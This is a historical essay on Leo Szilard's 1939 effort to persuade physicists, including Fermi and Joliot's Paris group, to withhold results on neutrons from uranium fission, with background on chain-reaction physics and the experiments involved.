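# The 1939 campaign among physicists to keep nuclear fission research secret

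## Fission, chain reactions and scientific publishing at the start of 1939

In early 1939 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard and a few fellow refugees from fascist Europe tried to get their colleagues to stop publishing results on the nuclear chain reaction, the process behind nuclear reactors and atomic bombs. They feared Germany would use those results. Leading physicists in the United States and Britain were willing to go along, as was Niels Bohr of Copenhagen, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused. Joliot, as he signed his papers that year, kept publishing, and the plan collapsed in April. In mid-1940 American physicists tried again and succeeded, with voluntary censorship run by a committee under Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin.

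### What a chain reaction needs

An atom's nucleus consists of protons, which carry a positive charge, and neutrons, which carry none. The number of protons determines the element, and every uranium nucleus has 92. The number of neutrons can vary, and these variants of an element are called isotopes. Natural uranium is 99.3 per cent uranium-238 and 0.7 per cent uranium-235. The number in each name is the total of protons and neutrons. The two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, which makes them very hard to separate.

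A neutron has no electric charge, so it can enter a nucleus without being repelled. When a uranium nucleus absorbs one, it may undergo fission, splitting into two large fragments that fly apart with about 200 million electronvolts of energy. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986) point out in *Nuclear Fission*, their study of how scientists reacted to the discovery, that the most energetic chemical reactions yield a few electronvolts per event and ordinary radioactive decay a few million. A single fission still releases only about 3 × 10^-11 joules, so getting useful energy or an explosion from uranium requires an enormous number of fissions, and therefore an enormous supply of neutrons. The obvious potential source was fission itself. If a splitting nucleus released neutrons of its own (secondary neutrons), these could split further nuclei. A chain reaction occurs when the neutrons from one fission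 cause, on average, at least one more.

If each fission causes two more, one fission leads to two, then four, then eight. A kilogram of uranium-235 holds roughly 2.6 × 10^24 nuclei, and 2^81 is about 2.4 × 10^24, so the reaction takes about 81 doublings to spread from one nucleus to the whole kilogram. Nearly all the fissions happen in the last few doublings; ten doublings before the end, the reaction has reached only about one nucleus in a thousand. If each fission instead causes 0.9 more on average, a thousand fissions lead to 900, then 810, and after fifty rounds about five. The reaction dies out after some ten thousand fissions in all. This calculation is idealised because it ignores the depletion of the fuel, but a real chain reaction also grows only if each fission causes more than one other on average.

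Whether uranium can sustain a chain reaction depends on ν, the average number of secondary neutrons per fission, and p, the fraction of them that cause another fission. Each fission causes ν × p more, so a chain reaction needs ν × p to be at least 1. Some neutrons escape through the surface of the uranium, impurities capture others, and uranium-238 absorbs many without splitting. If ν were 2, half of the neutrons would have to cause another fission; if it were 3.5, two in seven would be enough. If ν were 1 or less, a chain reaction would be impossible, because some loss is unavoidable. An experimenter can raise p with purer materials or a better arrangement but cannot change ν, so ν, now known to be about 2.5, was the decisive unknown in early 1939. At the end of January, nobody had yet published evidence that fission released any neutrons.

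The main way to improve p is to slow the neutrons down. Fission releases fast neutrons, but slow ones split uranium-235 far more readily. A moderator is a material, such as graphite or heavy water, whose light nuclei slow the neutrons in collisions without absorbing many of them. Physicists express the likelihood that a nucleus will absorb or scatter a neutron as an area, called a cross section, as though the nucleus were a target of that size. The unit is the barn, 10^-24 square centimetres, and a millibarn is a thousandth of that. A moderator with too large a cross section for absorption removes the surplus neutrons that the chain reaction needs. The quarrels over secrecy in 1939 were about the number of neutrons per fission, and one of the most important in 1940 was about the absorption cross section of carbon.

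### How the news got out

In 1934 Enrico Fermi's group in Rome bombarded uranium with neutrons and found new radioactive substances, which most physicists took for elements heavier than uranium. Laboratories in Berlin and Paris spent the next four years trying to identify them. In December 1938 the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that a product they had believed to be radium was barium, an element little more than half as heavy as uranium. This contradicted everything known in nuclear physics, and they allowed in their paper that "a series of unusual coincidences" might have misled them. They sent it on 22 December to the German weekly *Die Naturwissenschaften*, which published it on 6 January 1939.

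Hahn had meanwhile written to Lise Meitner, his longtime collaborator, who had fled Germany in July and was living in Sweden. Over Christmas, she and her nephew Otto Frisch, a physicist at Bohr's institute, worked out what had happened. In *Disintegration of Uranium by Neutrons*, Meitner and Frisch (1939) compared the nucleus to a drop of liquid, which is held together by surface tension. Electric charge weakens that tension, and they roughly estimated that it would vanish for a nucleus with about 100 protons. Uranium, with 92, is barely stable in shape, and a captured neutron can set it moving violently enough to divide. They calculated the energy from the repulsion between the fragments and found that the loss of mass in the split would supply the same amount. They called the process "fission", a word Frisch had got from a biologist. Their letter does not mention secondary neutrons or a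 chain reaction.

Frisch told Bohr about fission on 3 January, four days before Bohr sailed for the United States. Bohr promised to say nothing in America until Meitner and Frisch's letter was in press, so that they would get the credit. *Bringing the news of fission to America* (Stuewer, 1985) reconstructs what followed from the correspondence. Bohr spent the crossing working on the theory of fission with his colleague Léon Rosenfeld, but never mentioned the promise to him. They landed on 16 January. That evening, when Rosenfeld was asked whether he had anything to report, he told the physics club at Princeton about fission. Hahn and Strassmann's paper reached Princeton by the 20th, and on the 26th Bohr and Fermi, who was now at Columbia University in New York, opened a conference in Washington with the news.

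Physicists at Columbia had detected the fragments the day before. Johns Hopkins and the Carnegie Institution in Washington followed on the 28th, and Berkeley on the 31st, after Luis Alvarez read the story in a newspaper while having his hair cut. Joliot published his own confirmation on the 30th. Bohr's secret should have been easy to keep, since it only had to last a few weeks and nobody around him had a reason to betray it, but it lasted only until the end of his voyage.

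John Dunning, who had led the experiment at Columbia, wrote in his notebook on 27 January that the group had agreed to keep the matter "rigorously quiet" because of what the release of atomic energy might mean internationally. Badash and colleagues, who quote the entry, add that there was no chance of secrecy by then. Bohr and Fermi had spoken about fission the previous day.

### Letters, priority and openness

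Physicists announced new results in short letters to journals, most importantly *Nature*, a London weekly. Baldwin (2021), in *Ernest Rutherford's Ambitions*, traces this habit to Rutherford. In 1899, as a young professor in Montreal, he was preparing a paper on how thorium makes other substances radioactive when Marie and Pierre Curie published first on the same phenomenon. From 1901 he sent his preliminary findings to *Nature*, where a letter could appear within a week, because he feared being overlooked in Canada. He kept the full accounts for slower journals. His students and rivals copied him, and Baldwin's earlier paper, *'Keeping in the race'* (2013), describes the letters column as a major venue for new experimental findings by the outbreak of the Second World War. Speed was also the main reason Meitner and Frisch, two Austrians living in Scandinavia, wrote to *Nature*, according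 to Physics Today's *Rutherford, Bohr, and the rise of Nature* (2014).

The American counterpart was the *Physical Review*, edited by John Tate. Berkeley physicists routinely asked Tate for rapid publication, which according to Badash and colleagues meant about two weeks, and they got it. Alvarez and a colleague saw fission fragments on 31 January, and their report appeared in the 15 February issue. The same issue carried a letter Bohr had written on 7 February, arguing that slow neutrons split the rare isotope uranium-235. *Nature* could be slower when letters piled up. Meitner and Frisch's letter took 26 days and appeared on 11 February, after half a dozen laboratories had confirmed fission. Frisch later thought that he and Meitner should have told the editor it was urgent.

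Credit for a discovery went to whoever published first. That credit affected careers, Rutherford's among them, and funding. Badash and colleagues describe a system in which government paid mainly for research in its own laboratories, while university physicists answered to one another and to a few philanthropic foundations. A physicist with a reputation could raise funds more easily than one who came second, and the Paris group had this in mind in 1939, when it hoped to develop nuclear power. If two laboratories were doing the same experiment and one delayed publication, the other got the credit.

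Physicists did not always share their results immediately. In *Scientists with a secret* (1976), the basic historical account of the 1939 campaign, Weart distinguishes two kinds of secrecy. Scientists had for centuries withheld results until they were ready to publish, to keep garbled versions from spreading and competitors from exploiting a hint. Bohr's promise to Frisch was an example. This kind of secrecy was brief and served the author. Szilard wanted physicists to withhold results with no fixed end date, for the sake of something outside physics and against their own interests as authors.

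Secrecy was foreign to most of Szilard's colleagues. The leading British physicists who had heard an early version of his ideas in the mid-1930s found scientific secrecy "entirely alien", in Weart's phrase. Even the scientists who felt most responsible for what others did with their discoveries tended to abhor secrecy, because they thought that research shielded from open criticism would go wrong as well as slow down. No ministry classified university physics, and Badash and colleagues observe that there was no precedent for holding a scientist to account when others turned fundamental research to evil ends.

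### Why a bomb seemed remote

By the start of 1939, physicists had been arguing about atomic energy for nearly forty years, and the prevailing view among eminent physicists in the 1930s was that it would come to nothing. Rutherford said in 1933 that anyone who expected to use it with the means then available was "talking moonshine". His reason was that when experimenters fired protons at lithium, only about one in a hundred million hit a nucleus, so the experiment used far more energy than it released. Bohr said in 1936 that the goal seemed to recede as knowledge advanced. Joliot, however, said in his 1935 Nobel lecture that he expected scientists to find explosive nuclear transformations that would spread by chain reaction.

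Fission would remove Rutherford's objection if it released enough neutrons, and some people saw this immediately. Robert Oppenheimer at Berkeley was talking of bombs within hours of seeing the first evidence. On 11 February the American magazine *Science News Letter* made what Badash and colleagues believe was the first connection in print between fission and explosives, though it told its readers to discount prophecies of the world being "blown to bits". The idea of a uranium explosive was therefore public almost as soon as fission was. Physicists could no longer keep it secret, but they could still withhold evidence on whether such an explosive would work.

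Most physicists doubted that fission would lead to a chain reaction. Fermi thought it unlikely that a splitting nucleus would release enough neutrons. When a colleague in Copenhagen suggested a chain reaction to Frisch, he answered that in that case no uranium deposits would be left in the ground. He dismissed the idea too quickly, because ore is impure and scattered, and its failure to explode is weak evidence about refined uranium in a moderator. If a chain reaction proved possible, physicists pictured the weapon as a mass of natural uranium weighing tons. Szilard, the most alarmed of them, wrote at the end of March that a bomb would very likely be too heavy for an aeroplane, though a boat could carry it. Weart considers the sceptics entirely correct about the bomb as they conceived it, because natural uranium cannot be made into a bomb.

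Bohr's argument about uranium-235 suggested another route, separating the isotope, but he dismissed it. He told colleagues at Princeton that spring that separating enough of it "would take the entire efforts of a country". He was roughly right about the scale, since the American project eventually cost two billion dollars, but he did not foresee that a country would make the effort. Nobody yet knew how little of the isotope was needed. In the spring of 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, both by then in Birmingham, calculated that a few kilograms would be enough.

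In early 1939, a physicist whom Szilard asked to hold back a paper had to weigh a definite loss of credit against the danger of a weapon that was commonly thought to be a generation away, if it was ever built.

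## Szilard's plans for secrecy and the first neutron experiments, 1933 to March 1939

By the time Szilard heard of fission, he had been thinking about chain reactions for more than five years and had already tried once to get physicists to keep quiet about them. He fled Germany for England in 1933, after Hitler came to power, and helped raise money there for other refugees. According to the US Department of Energy's short biography *Leo Szilard*, the idea of a chain reaction came to him that September as he crossed a London street. If an element gave off more than one neutron for each one it absorbed, a large enough mass of it might sustain a chain reaction, and perhaps explode. James Chadwick had discovered the neutron only the year before, and nobody knew of an element that behaved like this.

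### A secret patent and a proposal to Oxford

Szilard applied for a British patent in 1934 and completed the specification in April 1935. British law let inventors assign weapons patents to the Crown in secret. Szilard assigned his to the Admiralty, and it did not appear in print until 1949. Weart quotes his warning to the government that there was a small but real possibility of building explosives "very many thousand times more powerful than ordinary bombs".

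The invention would not have worked. Szilard imagined that a neutron would make a nucleus radioactive and that the nucleus would then emit another neutron, or two. Nobody expected a nucleus to break in two. One of his main candidates was beryllium, from which a neutron is fairly easy to remove. But the incoming neutron still has to supply about 1.7 million electronvolts to remove it, so a neutron of 4 million electronvolts could cause at most two such reactions before the chain stopped. The reaction seemed to release energy in 1934 because the accepted atomic masses were wrong. Elsewhere in the specification, Szilard relied on particles made of two or four neutrons bound together, which nobody had observed. An early version of the application did mention uranium and thorium, but only because they emit alpha particles, which has nothing to do with whether they can sustain a chain reaction.

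Historians disagree about what the patent was for. Weart presents it as an attempt to restrict what others did with Szilard's work, by the only means then open to a scientist. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, gave the researcher Katja Grace a different account in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014). Technical and security experts had to examine a military patent closely, and Wellerstein thinks Szilard filed one to bring the idea to their attention, hoping they would pay for research. He doubts that Szilard expected a patent to stop the Germans, or feared them as much in 1934 as in 1939.

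Szilard may well have wanted both to get officials' attention by telling them about a bomb and to keep the document from everyone else by asking them to hold it secret. The patent brought him no funds. It also did little to hide the idea, because the secrecy covered only one document and any other physicist could still think of the same thing.

In 1935 Szilard turned to other physicists, telling one British professor that his ideas could cause an industrial revolution but might cause a disaster first, and that the scientists in the field would need something like a conspiracy. He proposed an agreement to Frederick Lindemann, the head of physics at Oxford, under which physicists would share dangerous experimental results only with nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries. He predicted that many would think it "premature to take some action" until it was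 too late to take any.

Under the plan as Weart describes it, a physicist who kept a result out of the journals would have had no way to prove he had found it first. Szilard addressed this problem only in 1939.

The leading British physicists were cool toward Szilard's plans, partly because they disliked secrecy. They also thought the chain reaction would not work, and they were right about every mechanism he had in mind at the time. They distrusted the patent too, because a physicist who patented his ideas looked to them like a man after money. That suspicion seems unfair, since Szilard had assigned the patent to the Admiralty, and Wellerstein points out that physicists of Szilard's generation often took out patents so that any profits would go back into research. But Wellerstein thinks the physicists had good reason to be unconvinced. Szilard was asking them to presume a nuclear process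 that no experiment had ever shown, and some of them took him for a crank.

It is hard to blame Szilard's colleagues, since he wanted them to give up open publication over a reaction that had no known fuel. Such an agreement is easiest to make before anyone has a result worth publishing, but that is also when there is the least evidence that it is needed.

### Fission brings the idea back

Szilard went on testing elements. He moved to the United States in January 1938 and resigned from Oxford after the Munich crisis that autumn, certain that war was coming. He had some hope for indium, a metal with puzzling radioactive forms, but two weeks of experiments in Rochester, New York, showed that neutrons were not splitting it. He had not yet tested uranium. On 21 December 1938, the day before Hahn and Strassmann sent off their paper, he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent because he could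 not make the process work.

Szilard learned of fission in Princeton from Eugene Wigner, a friend and fellow Hungarian, who was in hospital with jaundice. He later dated this to early January, but it cannot have been before the evening of the 16th, when Rosenfeld let the news out. Szilard saw at once why fission might release neutrons. Heavy nuclei need more neutrons for each proton than medium-sized ones do. A uranium-235 nucleus that has just absorbed a neutron holds 92 protons and 144 neutrons. If it splits into barium and krypton, the fragments together have 12 more neutrons than the heaviest stable forms of those elements, which hold 82 and 50. Most of the surplus disappears as neutrons inside the fragments turn into protons, but Szilard was sure that the fragments would release some.

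On 25 January 1939, in a letter quoted by the Nuclear Museum, Szilard told the financier Lewis Strauss of a "very sensational new development in nuclear physics". Soon after hearing of the discovery of fission, he wrote that it had revived "all the hopes and fears" of 1934 and 1935. On 26 January he cabled the Admiralty to keep the patent in force.

Szilard now wanted to find out by experiment whether fission released neutrons and, if it did, to keep the result secret. He most needed to reach Fermi and Joliot, whom he thought most likely to have the same idea. He meant to see Fermi straight away, but he went out in the Princeton rain without overshoes, caught a fever and spent a week or more in bed. By the time he was up again, Fermi had already talked about neutrons and a possible chain reaction at the conference in Washington.

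### "Nuts!"

Fermi had been in New York for only a few weeks. He had left Italy because its new race laws threatened his wife, who was Jewish, and he was now the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia, where Szilard had no position. Szilard first went to Isidor Rabi, a professor in the department, and asked him to tell Fermi that fission probably released neutrons, that this might lead to bombs, and that physicists ought to keep the matter secret. When Szilard came back a few days later, Rabi told him that Fermi had said "Nuts!"

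Rabi could not say why, so the two of them went to Fermi's office to ask. Fermi said there was a "remote possibility" that fission released neutrons and that someone could then make a chain reaction. Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said 10 per cent. Rabi replied that this was "not a remote possibility if it means that we may die of it". He said that if he had pneumonia and a doctor gave him a 10 per cent chance of dying, he would get excited about it.

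The story comes from reminiscences that Szilard dictated in 1960, published in *The Intellectual Migration*. Szilard thought that his and Fermi's positions diverged that day. Both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down the chance of a chain reaction, while Szilard took it to mean assuming that one would happen and taking every precaution.

Nobody in the room disputed Fermi's estimate of 10 per cent. Fermi could picture the danger; according to one account, which Weart cites, he had roughly calculated the hole that a kilogram of uranium would blow in Manhattan. But his estimate also meant a 90 per cent chance that there would be nothing to hide, and that physicists would have broken with their own customs for no reason. Szilard was concerned with the other 10 per cent, and he thought a delay in publishing was a small sacrifice to guard against it. A better estimate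 would not have settled the disagreement unless it had been close to zero or 100 per cent.

Szilard later said that he and Fermi rarely disagreed about science, only about "principles of action in the face of the approaching war" (quoted in Byers, 2002, *Fermi and Szilard*). This slightly understates their scientific disagreement, since Szilard believed that someone could build a bomb and Fermi was sceptical.

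### Two letters to Paris

In late January a telegram from Hans von Halban, one of Joliot's collaborators, came to Columbia for George Placzek, a physicist who had just arrived from Paris. A secretary opened it by mistake, and Szilard learned that it read "JOLIOT'S EXPERIMENTS SECRET." He guessed that Joliot was looking for secondary neutrons and had decided to keep the work quiet for the time being.

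Szilard had misread the telegram. Weart points out that Joliot began his fission experiments only in late January, after Placzek had left Paris. What Halban meant remains unclear. Szilard's conclusion was still correct, because Joliot's group was by then working on fission. Joliot had also realized independently that fission should release neutrons, which would make a chain reaction possible. According to Europhysics News (2009), he formed a team with Halban and Lew Kowarski to test this by experiment.

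Szilard decided to write to Joliot. In November 1937 Joliot had offered him the use of an accelerator at his Laboratoire de Synthèse Atomique for an experiment Szilard had in mind, once the staff had finished rebuilding the accelerator to reach 2.5 million volts (Joliot, 1937).

On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Joliot. He said his only reason for writing was the remote possibility that he would have to send a cable in some weeks, which the letter would help Joliot understand. He called it "merely a precaution, and we hope an unnecessary precaution". If fission released more than one neutron, he explained, a chain reaction would be possible, and this might lead to bombs that would be extremely dangerous, "particularly in the hands of certain governments". Physicists in New York had been discussing whether to stop publishing on the subject and whether to ask colleagues in England and France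 to do the same, but they had reached no definite conclusion. Szilard would cable if they took definite steps. He wrote that Fermi was in charge of experiments at Columbia and might be the first to get reliable results, but that it would also be valuable if Joliot got them sooner. If Joliot came to think that physicists should hold certain things back, Szilard added, Americans would give Joliot's opinion serious consideration.

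In the letter, Szilard told Joliot that he might later ask him to withhold results, but did not yet do so. He remembered it differently in his reminiscences, where he said he had told Joliot that there should be no publication if fission turned out to release neutrons. In a later note among his papers, he described the letter as suggesting that Joliot "collaborate with us in keeping any positive results secret".

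Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot. He said he was trying to understand what happened in uranium fission, as he supposed every nuclear physics laboratory was. He asked Joliot to help another refugee scientist from Italy and did not mention secrecy.

Joliot, Halban and Kowarski did not answer Szilard's letter. Weart thinks that they took it for a purely personal venture, and that Fermi's letter must have strengthened that impression. They had no reason to suppose that Fermi would wait if they did. The two letters gave Joliot more reason to hurry than to wait, because Szilard had told him that the question was momentous and that Fermi might answer it first, and Fermi had confirmed that he was working on it. When weeks passed without a cable, the French, as Kowarski recalled, "considered that probably the whole idea was abandoned", and they published.

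Szilard was partly responsible for the silence. He had promised to cable when his colleagues took definite steps, and they took none until the second half of March. He had his own proof of secondary neutrons on 3 March but did not cable Paris about it. Joliot heard nothing more until 31 March, eight weeks after the letter, when Szilard's friends sent the first of the spring's cables.

### How to find a secondary neutron

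Neutrons from fission were hard to detect because experimenters had to fire neutrons at uranium to cause fission. The source gave off far more neutrons than the fissions did, and neutrons are identical. The work needed a strong radioactive source, some ingenuity and an interest in chain reactions, and Weart concludes that only physicists at Columbia and in Paris were attempting it. Columbia had two experiments under way, on different floors of the same building.

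Szilard and Walter Zinn, an instructor at City College in New York, told the two kinds of neutron apart by their energy. Szilard had realized that if he used slow neutrons to cause the fissions, any fast neutrons that came out had to come from the uranium. He cabled Lindemann for a block of beryllium he had left at Oxford. Gamma rays from radium placed inside the block would knock neutrons of fairly low energy out of the beryllium. Zinn had already built a suitable detector, so they lacked only the radium. Szilard's wealthy friends wanted to know how sure he was that the experiment would work. He eventually borrowed 2,000 dollars from Benjamin Liebowitz, a less wealthy inventor, and rented a gram of radium.

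The dates do not quite fit Szilard's version. According to notes filed with *Book 1960*, a typescript of his recollections, he and Zinn did the experiment on 3 March, but Liebowitz's cheque was dated 9 March. Szilard may have rented the radium on credit or made an earlier payment. George Pegram, dean and head of the physics department, had let him in as a guest for three months from 1 March. Szilard later wondered whether the idea had seemed "a little too fantastic to be entirely respectable".

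*Instantaneous Emission of Fast Neutrons in the Interaction of Slow Neutrons* (Szilard and Zinn, 1939) describes the apparatus. The radium and beryllium sat in paraffin wax, which slowed the neutrons further. Near them was a box with 2,300 grams of uranium oxide and a chamber full of helium. A fast neutron that hits a helium nucleus can pass on up to 64 per cent of its energy, and the recoiling nucleus leaves a trail of charge in the gas, which the experimenters saw as a pulse on a screen. A slow neutron has too little energy to produce such a pulse. As a precaution, they also capped the chamber with cadmium, a metal that absorbs slow neutrons and lets fast ones through.

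For the test, they used a second sheet of cadmium, half a millimetre thick, which they could slide around the uranium. With the sheet in place, slow neutrons could not reach the uranium and hardly any nuclei split. Changing nothing else, they counted 5 pulses a minute with the sheet on and about 50 with it off, and attributed the difference of 45 to fast neutrons from the uranium. They repeated the measurement with lead instead of uranium as a control.

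A draft of 13 March, *Instantaneous emission of fast neutrons in the interaction of slow neutrons* (1939), reports a further check. Counting only the most energetic recoils gave about 80 in ten minutes with uranium and 4 without it. The ratio had risen from roughly 10:1 to 20:1, as it should if the uranium was giving off fast neutrons.

Getting from pulses to a number of neutrons per fission took several more steps.

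1. They put a chamber lined with uranium oxide where the helium chamber had been, and counted about 45 fissions a minute in it.
2. Fission fragments can escape only from a thin surface layer, about 0.005 grams per square centimetre. The lining covered 25 square centimetres, so the fissions they counted had happened in some 0.13 grams of oxide.
3. The box held 2,300 grams, nearly 18,000 times as much, which meant about 800,000 fissions a minute.
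4. They worked out what share of the neutrons from those fissions would meet the helium chamber and strike a nucleus there, using a cross section for helium of 3.5 barns.

The calculation gave about two neutrons per fission. At that rate the uranium was emitting about 1.6 million neutrons a minute and the chamber was registering one in 35,000, so a small mistake about the chamber would have changed the result greatly. Szilard and Zinn knew this. They called the result a rough estimate, mainly because the cross section of helium varies considerably with the neutron's energy, and claimed only that the number was of the order of one. Step 3 also assumes that slow neutrons reached the middle of the box as easily as they reached the thin lining.

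Szilard and Zinn also wanted to know when the neutrons came out. Richard Roberts and colleagues at the Carnegie Institution had just reported that uranium went on emitting neutrons for some seconds after the bombardment stopped. Szilard and Zinn irradiated their uranium, quickly removed the radium from the beryllium and watched the screen for 15 seconds, repeating this fifty times. At the earlier rate they would have counted more than 500 pulses, but they saw two. Nearly all the neutrons they had found must therefore have come out within a second of fission, and on theoretical grounds they expected the time to be far shorter. Szilard recalled having "very little doubt" that night that the world was headed for grief.

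Fermi, his graduate student Herbert Anderson and H. B. Hanstein measured the total number of neutrons, regardless of their energy. They put a neutron source in a tank of water, which slows every neutron whatever its origin, and measured the slow neutrons at various places to get a total for the whole tank, with and without uranium. Uranium that only absorbed neutrons would lower the total. If it absorbed 100 neutrons and emitted 130, the total would rise by 30. *Neutron Production and Absorption in Uranium* (Anderson, Fermi and Szilard, 1939) reports a later experiment that used the same principle to find whether uranium emitted more neutrons than it absorbed.

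This method measures almost directly whether uranium produces more neutrons than it consumes, which is what matters for a chain reaction. It is less reliable for finding the number per fission, because uranium-238 absorbs many neutrons without splitting, and the experimenter has to estimate how many. The source's neutrons also must not be too fast. A fast enough neutron can knock another out of a nucleus without splitting it, so extra neutrons in the tank would not prove that fission was producing them. Fermi began with a source of fast neutrons, and Szilard recalled that the experiment did not work well. Fermi then borrowed Szilard's radium and beryllium, and the secondary neutrons showed up. Szilard and Zinn found their own results consistent with his, and Weart gives the Columbia group's estimate as about two neutrons per fission.

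In Paris, Halban, Joliot and Kowarski surrounded a neutron source with a solution of a uranium salt and measured the density of slow neutrons at increasing distances from the centre. They then did the same with a solution of ammonium nitrate, which contains no uranium. The uranium solution had fewer slow neutrons near the source, as expected, since uranium absorbs them, but it had more farther out. Absorption could not have produced an excess, so new neutrons had to be entering the solution. Secondary neutrons from fission would account for the pattern, because they start out fast, wherever a nucleus splits, and travel some way before the water slows them down.

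*Liberation of Neutrons in the Nuclear Explosion of Uranium*, which the Paris group published in *Nature*, showed that fission released neutrons but not how many. The group estimated the number in a second paper in April.

The agreement between the three experiments is strong evidence because each was open to different errors. An error in the helium cross section would not have affected Fermi's tank experiment, and a mistake about absorption in uranium would not have affected Szilard's count of fast neutrons. The experiments were much less conclusive about whether a chain reaction was possible. The Columbia group thought it was only barely possible with about two neutrons per fission.

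### The middle of March

In their draft of 13 March, Szilard and Zinn also discussed whether a chain reaction could be maintained in uranium. They warned that an average of more than one neutron per fission might not be enough, because uranium could also capture neutrons without splitting, and they seem to have suggested altering the proportion of uranium-235 to reduce that loss. The letter they dated 16 March includes none of this and does not contain the words "chain reaction". They may have cut these passages only to shorten the letter, but the passages were also the ones Szilard would least have wanted a German physicist to read. They made the cuts before anyone at Columbia had agreed to a policy.

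On 15 March, while the group was finishing its papers, German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia. Until then, Hitler had taken only territory with a largely German population, and many people now concluded that he meant to start a general war. The physicists sent both papers to the *Physical Review* the next day.

Wigner had meanwhile come to New York and told Pegram, Fermi and Szilard that the matter was too serious for them to handle alone and they had to inform the government. He telephoned Charles Edison at the Navy Department and arranged for Fermi to speak to a committee in Washington. Fermi described the possibilities "in his cautious way", as Szilard put it, and nothing came of it. One of the Navy's advisers called a physicist he knew to ask who Fermi was and whether he was a Fascist.

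This may have been why Fermi was in Washington when Szilard met him there, on about 19 March by Weart's reckoning. Edward Teller, a third Hungarian refugee, lived in the city and joined them. Szilard and Teller wanted to keep the neutron results secret. The idea repelled Fermi, who regarded publication as basic to scientific morality. After a long discussion he said that this was a democracy, and that if the majority was against publishing he would go along with it. Szilard and Teller outvoted him, and he agreed to go back to New York and advise Pegram to have the papers held indefinitely.

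Fermi's concession was generous but fragile. His views on secrecy and the danger had not changed, but he had agreed to accept a vote among three people, two of whom held the same view, on a matter that also concerned Zinn, Anderson, Hanstein and Pegram.

Szilard and Weart disagree about when the authors asked for the delay. Szilard remembered that they sent the request with the papers, to give themselves time to decide, whereas Weart places it after the meeting in Washington. The publisher's correspondence supports Weart's account. When Szilard submitted another paper in February 1940 with a request to hold it, Mitchell (1940), publications manager at the American Institute of Physics, kept the manuscript back from the printer. But in March 1939 she had scheduled his letter with Zinn for the 1 April issue, and she did not send him a card moving it to 15 April until the 28th. She is unlikely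 to have scheduled it for the earlier issue if it had arrived with a request to hold it. The delay may also never have been indefinite, since the publisher already had a date for at least one of the papers when Szilard's friends cabled Paris three days after the card that they were still on hold.

Szilard and Weart also differ slightly on how the news from Paris arrived. Szilard recalled that he, Fermi and Teller were still in Washington when they learned that Joliot's group had sent a note to *Nature* reporting neutrons from fission. In Weart's account, Szilard was about to cable Joliot when he heard that the note was already in print. Both could be true. The issue of *Nature* is dated 18 March, the day before the meeting, and Science Service, an American science news agency, had summarised the French results in a release dated the 16th. Printed copies of *Nature* crossed the Atlantic by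 ship, so the three men probably heard from a news report. The French had dated their note 8 March, eight days before Columbia sent its papers to the *Physical Review*.

Fermi now said that they should publish everything, since there was no longer a secret to keep. Szilard disagreed, because the French had reported that fission released neutrons but not how many, and whether a chain reaction was possible depended on that number. He also thought that Columbia had bargaining power. If the Americans kept withholding their results, they would know Joliot's results without his knowing theirs, and he would eventually have to agree to secrecy.

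This overlooked the fact that, as long as Columbia kept silent, Joliot would get the credit for work that Fermi and Szilard had also done. Szilard's threat could work only if Joliot needed Columbia's data more than he wanted priority, and he had just shown that he could get the data himself.

Neither Fermi nor Szilard would change his position, so they agreed to leave the decision to Pegram, who took some time to make it.

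## The proposed pact and the French refusal, March and April 1939

While Pegram was deciding, Szilard and his friends looked for allies. One friend, the Austrian refugee physicist Victor Weisskopf, was close to Halban and could reach Joliot through him. Weisskopf said in the American Institute of Physics' *Oral history interview with Victor Frederick Weisskopf, 1975 January 31* (1975) that he had known Halban's father well in Zurich. Szilard and Weisskopf drafted a cable asking Halban to inform Joliot, and Weisskopf signed it and sent it on 31 March 1939.

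Weisskopf told Weart that he and the others knew "this was a hopeless thing but we thought we had to try". In an interview with WGBH, a Boston broadcaster, he remembered planning the approach with Szilard, Wigner and Einstein. He was probably combining two episodes, since Szilard recalled in *The Intellectual Migration* that Einstein did not hear of a possible chain reaction until that summer.

### The terms

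The wording of the cable survives in the correspondence of Joliot and Szilard. Weisskopf reported that several physicists had sent papers on the same subject to the *Physical Review* and had agreed to delay them, for the reasons in Szilard's letter of 2 February. He asked whether Joliot would do the same "until further notice", and proposed an arrangement:

- Physicists would go on sending papers to journals as usual.
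- The journals would put off printing them until it was certain that nobody need fear harmful consequences.
- In the meantime, authors would send their manuscripts to cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark.
- Weisskopf's circle would ask two British physicists to bring in *Nature* and the *Proceedings of the Royal Society*.

Sending papers to journals addressed the fear of losing priority, which Szilard's 1935 plan had not addressed. An editor could confirm when a physicist had submitted a paper, even if its publication was delayed for years. The *Physical Review* acknowledged manuscripts with a card, and one that Szilard received in 1940 is still with the letter from Mitchell.

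A paper held in an editor's file could settle a dispute over who was first, but a physicist's reputation depended on other people reading the work. An unpublished paper would do little to help a young researcher find a post or a professor get money from a ministry.

Weisskopf also raised the question of priority, which cannot have soothed the French. He opened the cable by pointing out that the Americans had submitted their papers before the French note appeared. They had done so by two days, going by the date on the issue of *Nature*, but the French had written their note before Columbia sent anything. Weisskopf told WGBH that the French thought "we didn't want the competition". He denied that motive, but the cable's opening may have helped give them the idea.

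Exchanging manuscripts addressed the complaint that secrecy would slow research and shield mistakes from criticism, because physicists in the cooperating laboratories would still read and check one another's work. It would also give physicists a selfish reason to join, since anyone who stayed out would miss what the others found. But each extra copy would increase the risk of a leak.

Weisskopf and Szilard wanted the journals to hold everyone's papers, because a physicist who held one back risked a rival publishing the same result first. Weisskopf named two British journals, and the group could approach the *Physical Review* through its editor. He named no French journal, so a physicist in Paris could have published at home even if every journal on the list had cooperated.

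The plan was vaguest about how the secrecy would end. Nobody in 1939 could be certain that a result on chain reactions was harmless, and Weisskopf's cable named no one to make that judgment. In practice, he was asking Joliot to withhold his results for as long as Europe was dangerous, on the word of people Joliot could not identify.

### Who agreed

On the same day, Weisskopf cabled Patrick Blackett, a leading British physicist at Manchester, saying that the Americans were delaying their papers because of a "remote but not negligible" chance of grave misuse in Europe. He asked whether Blackett could get the two British journals to cooperate. Blackett answered on 3 April that he had passed the suggestion on and was waiting for a letter with details. He and John Cockcroft, another prominent physicist, promised their support. Neither controlled the journals, and Weart writes only that *Nature*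 and the Royal Society "were expected to cooperate".

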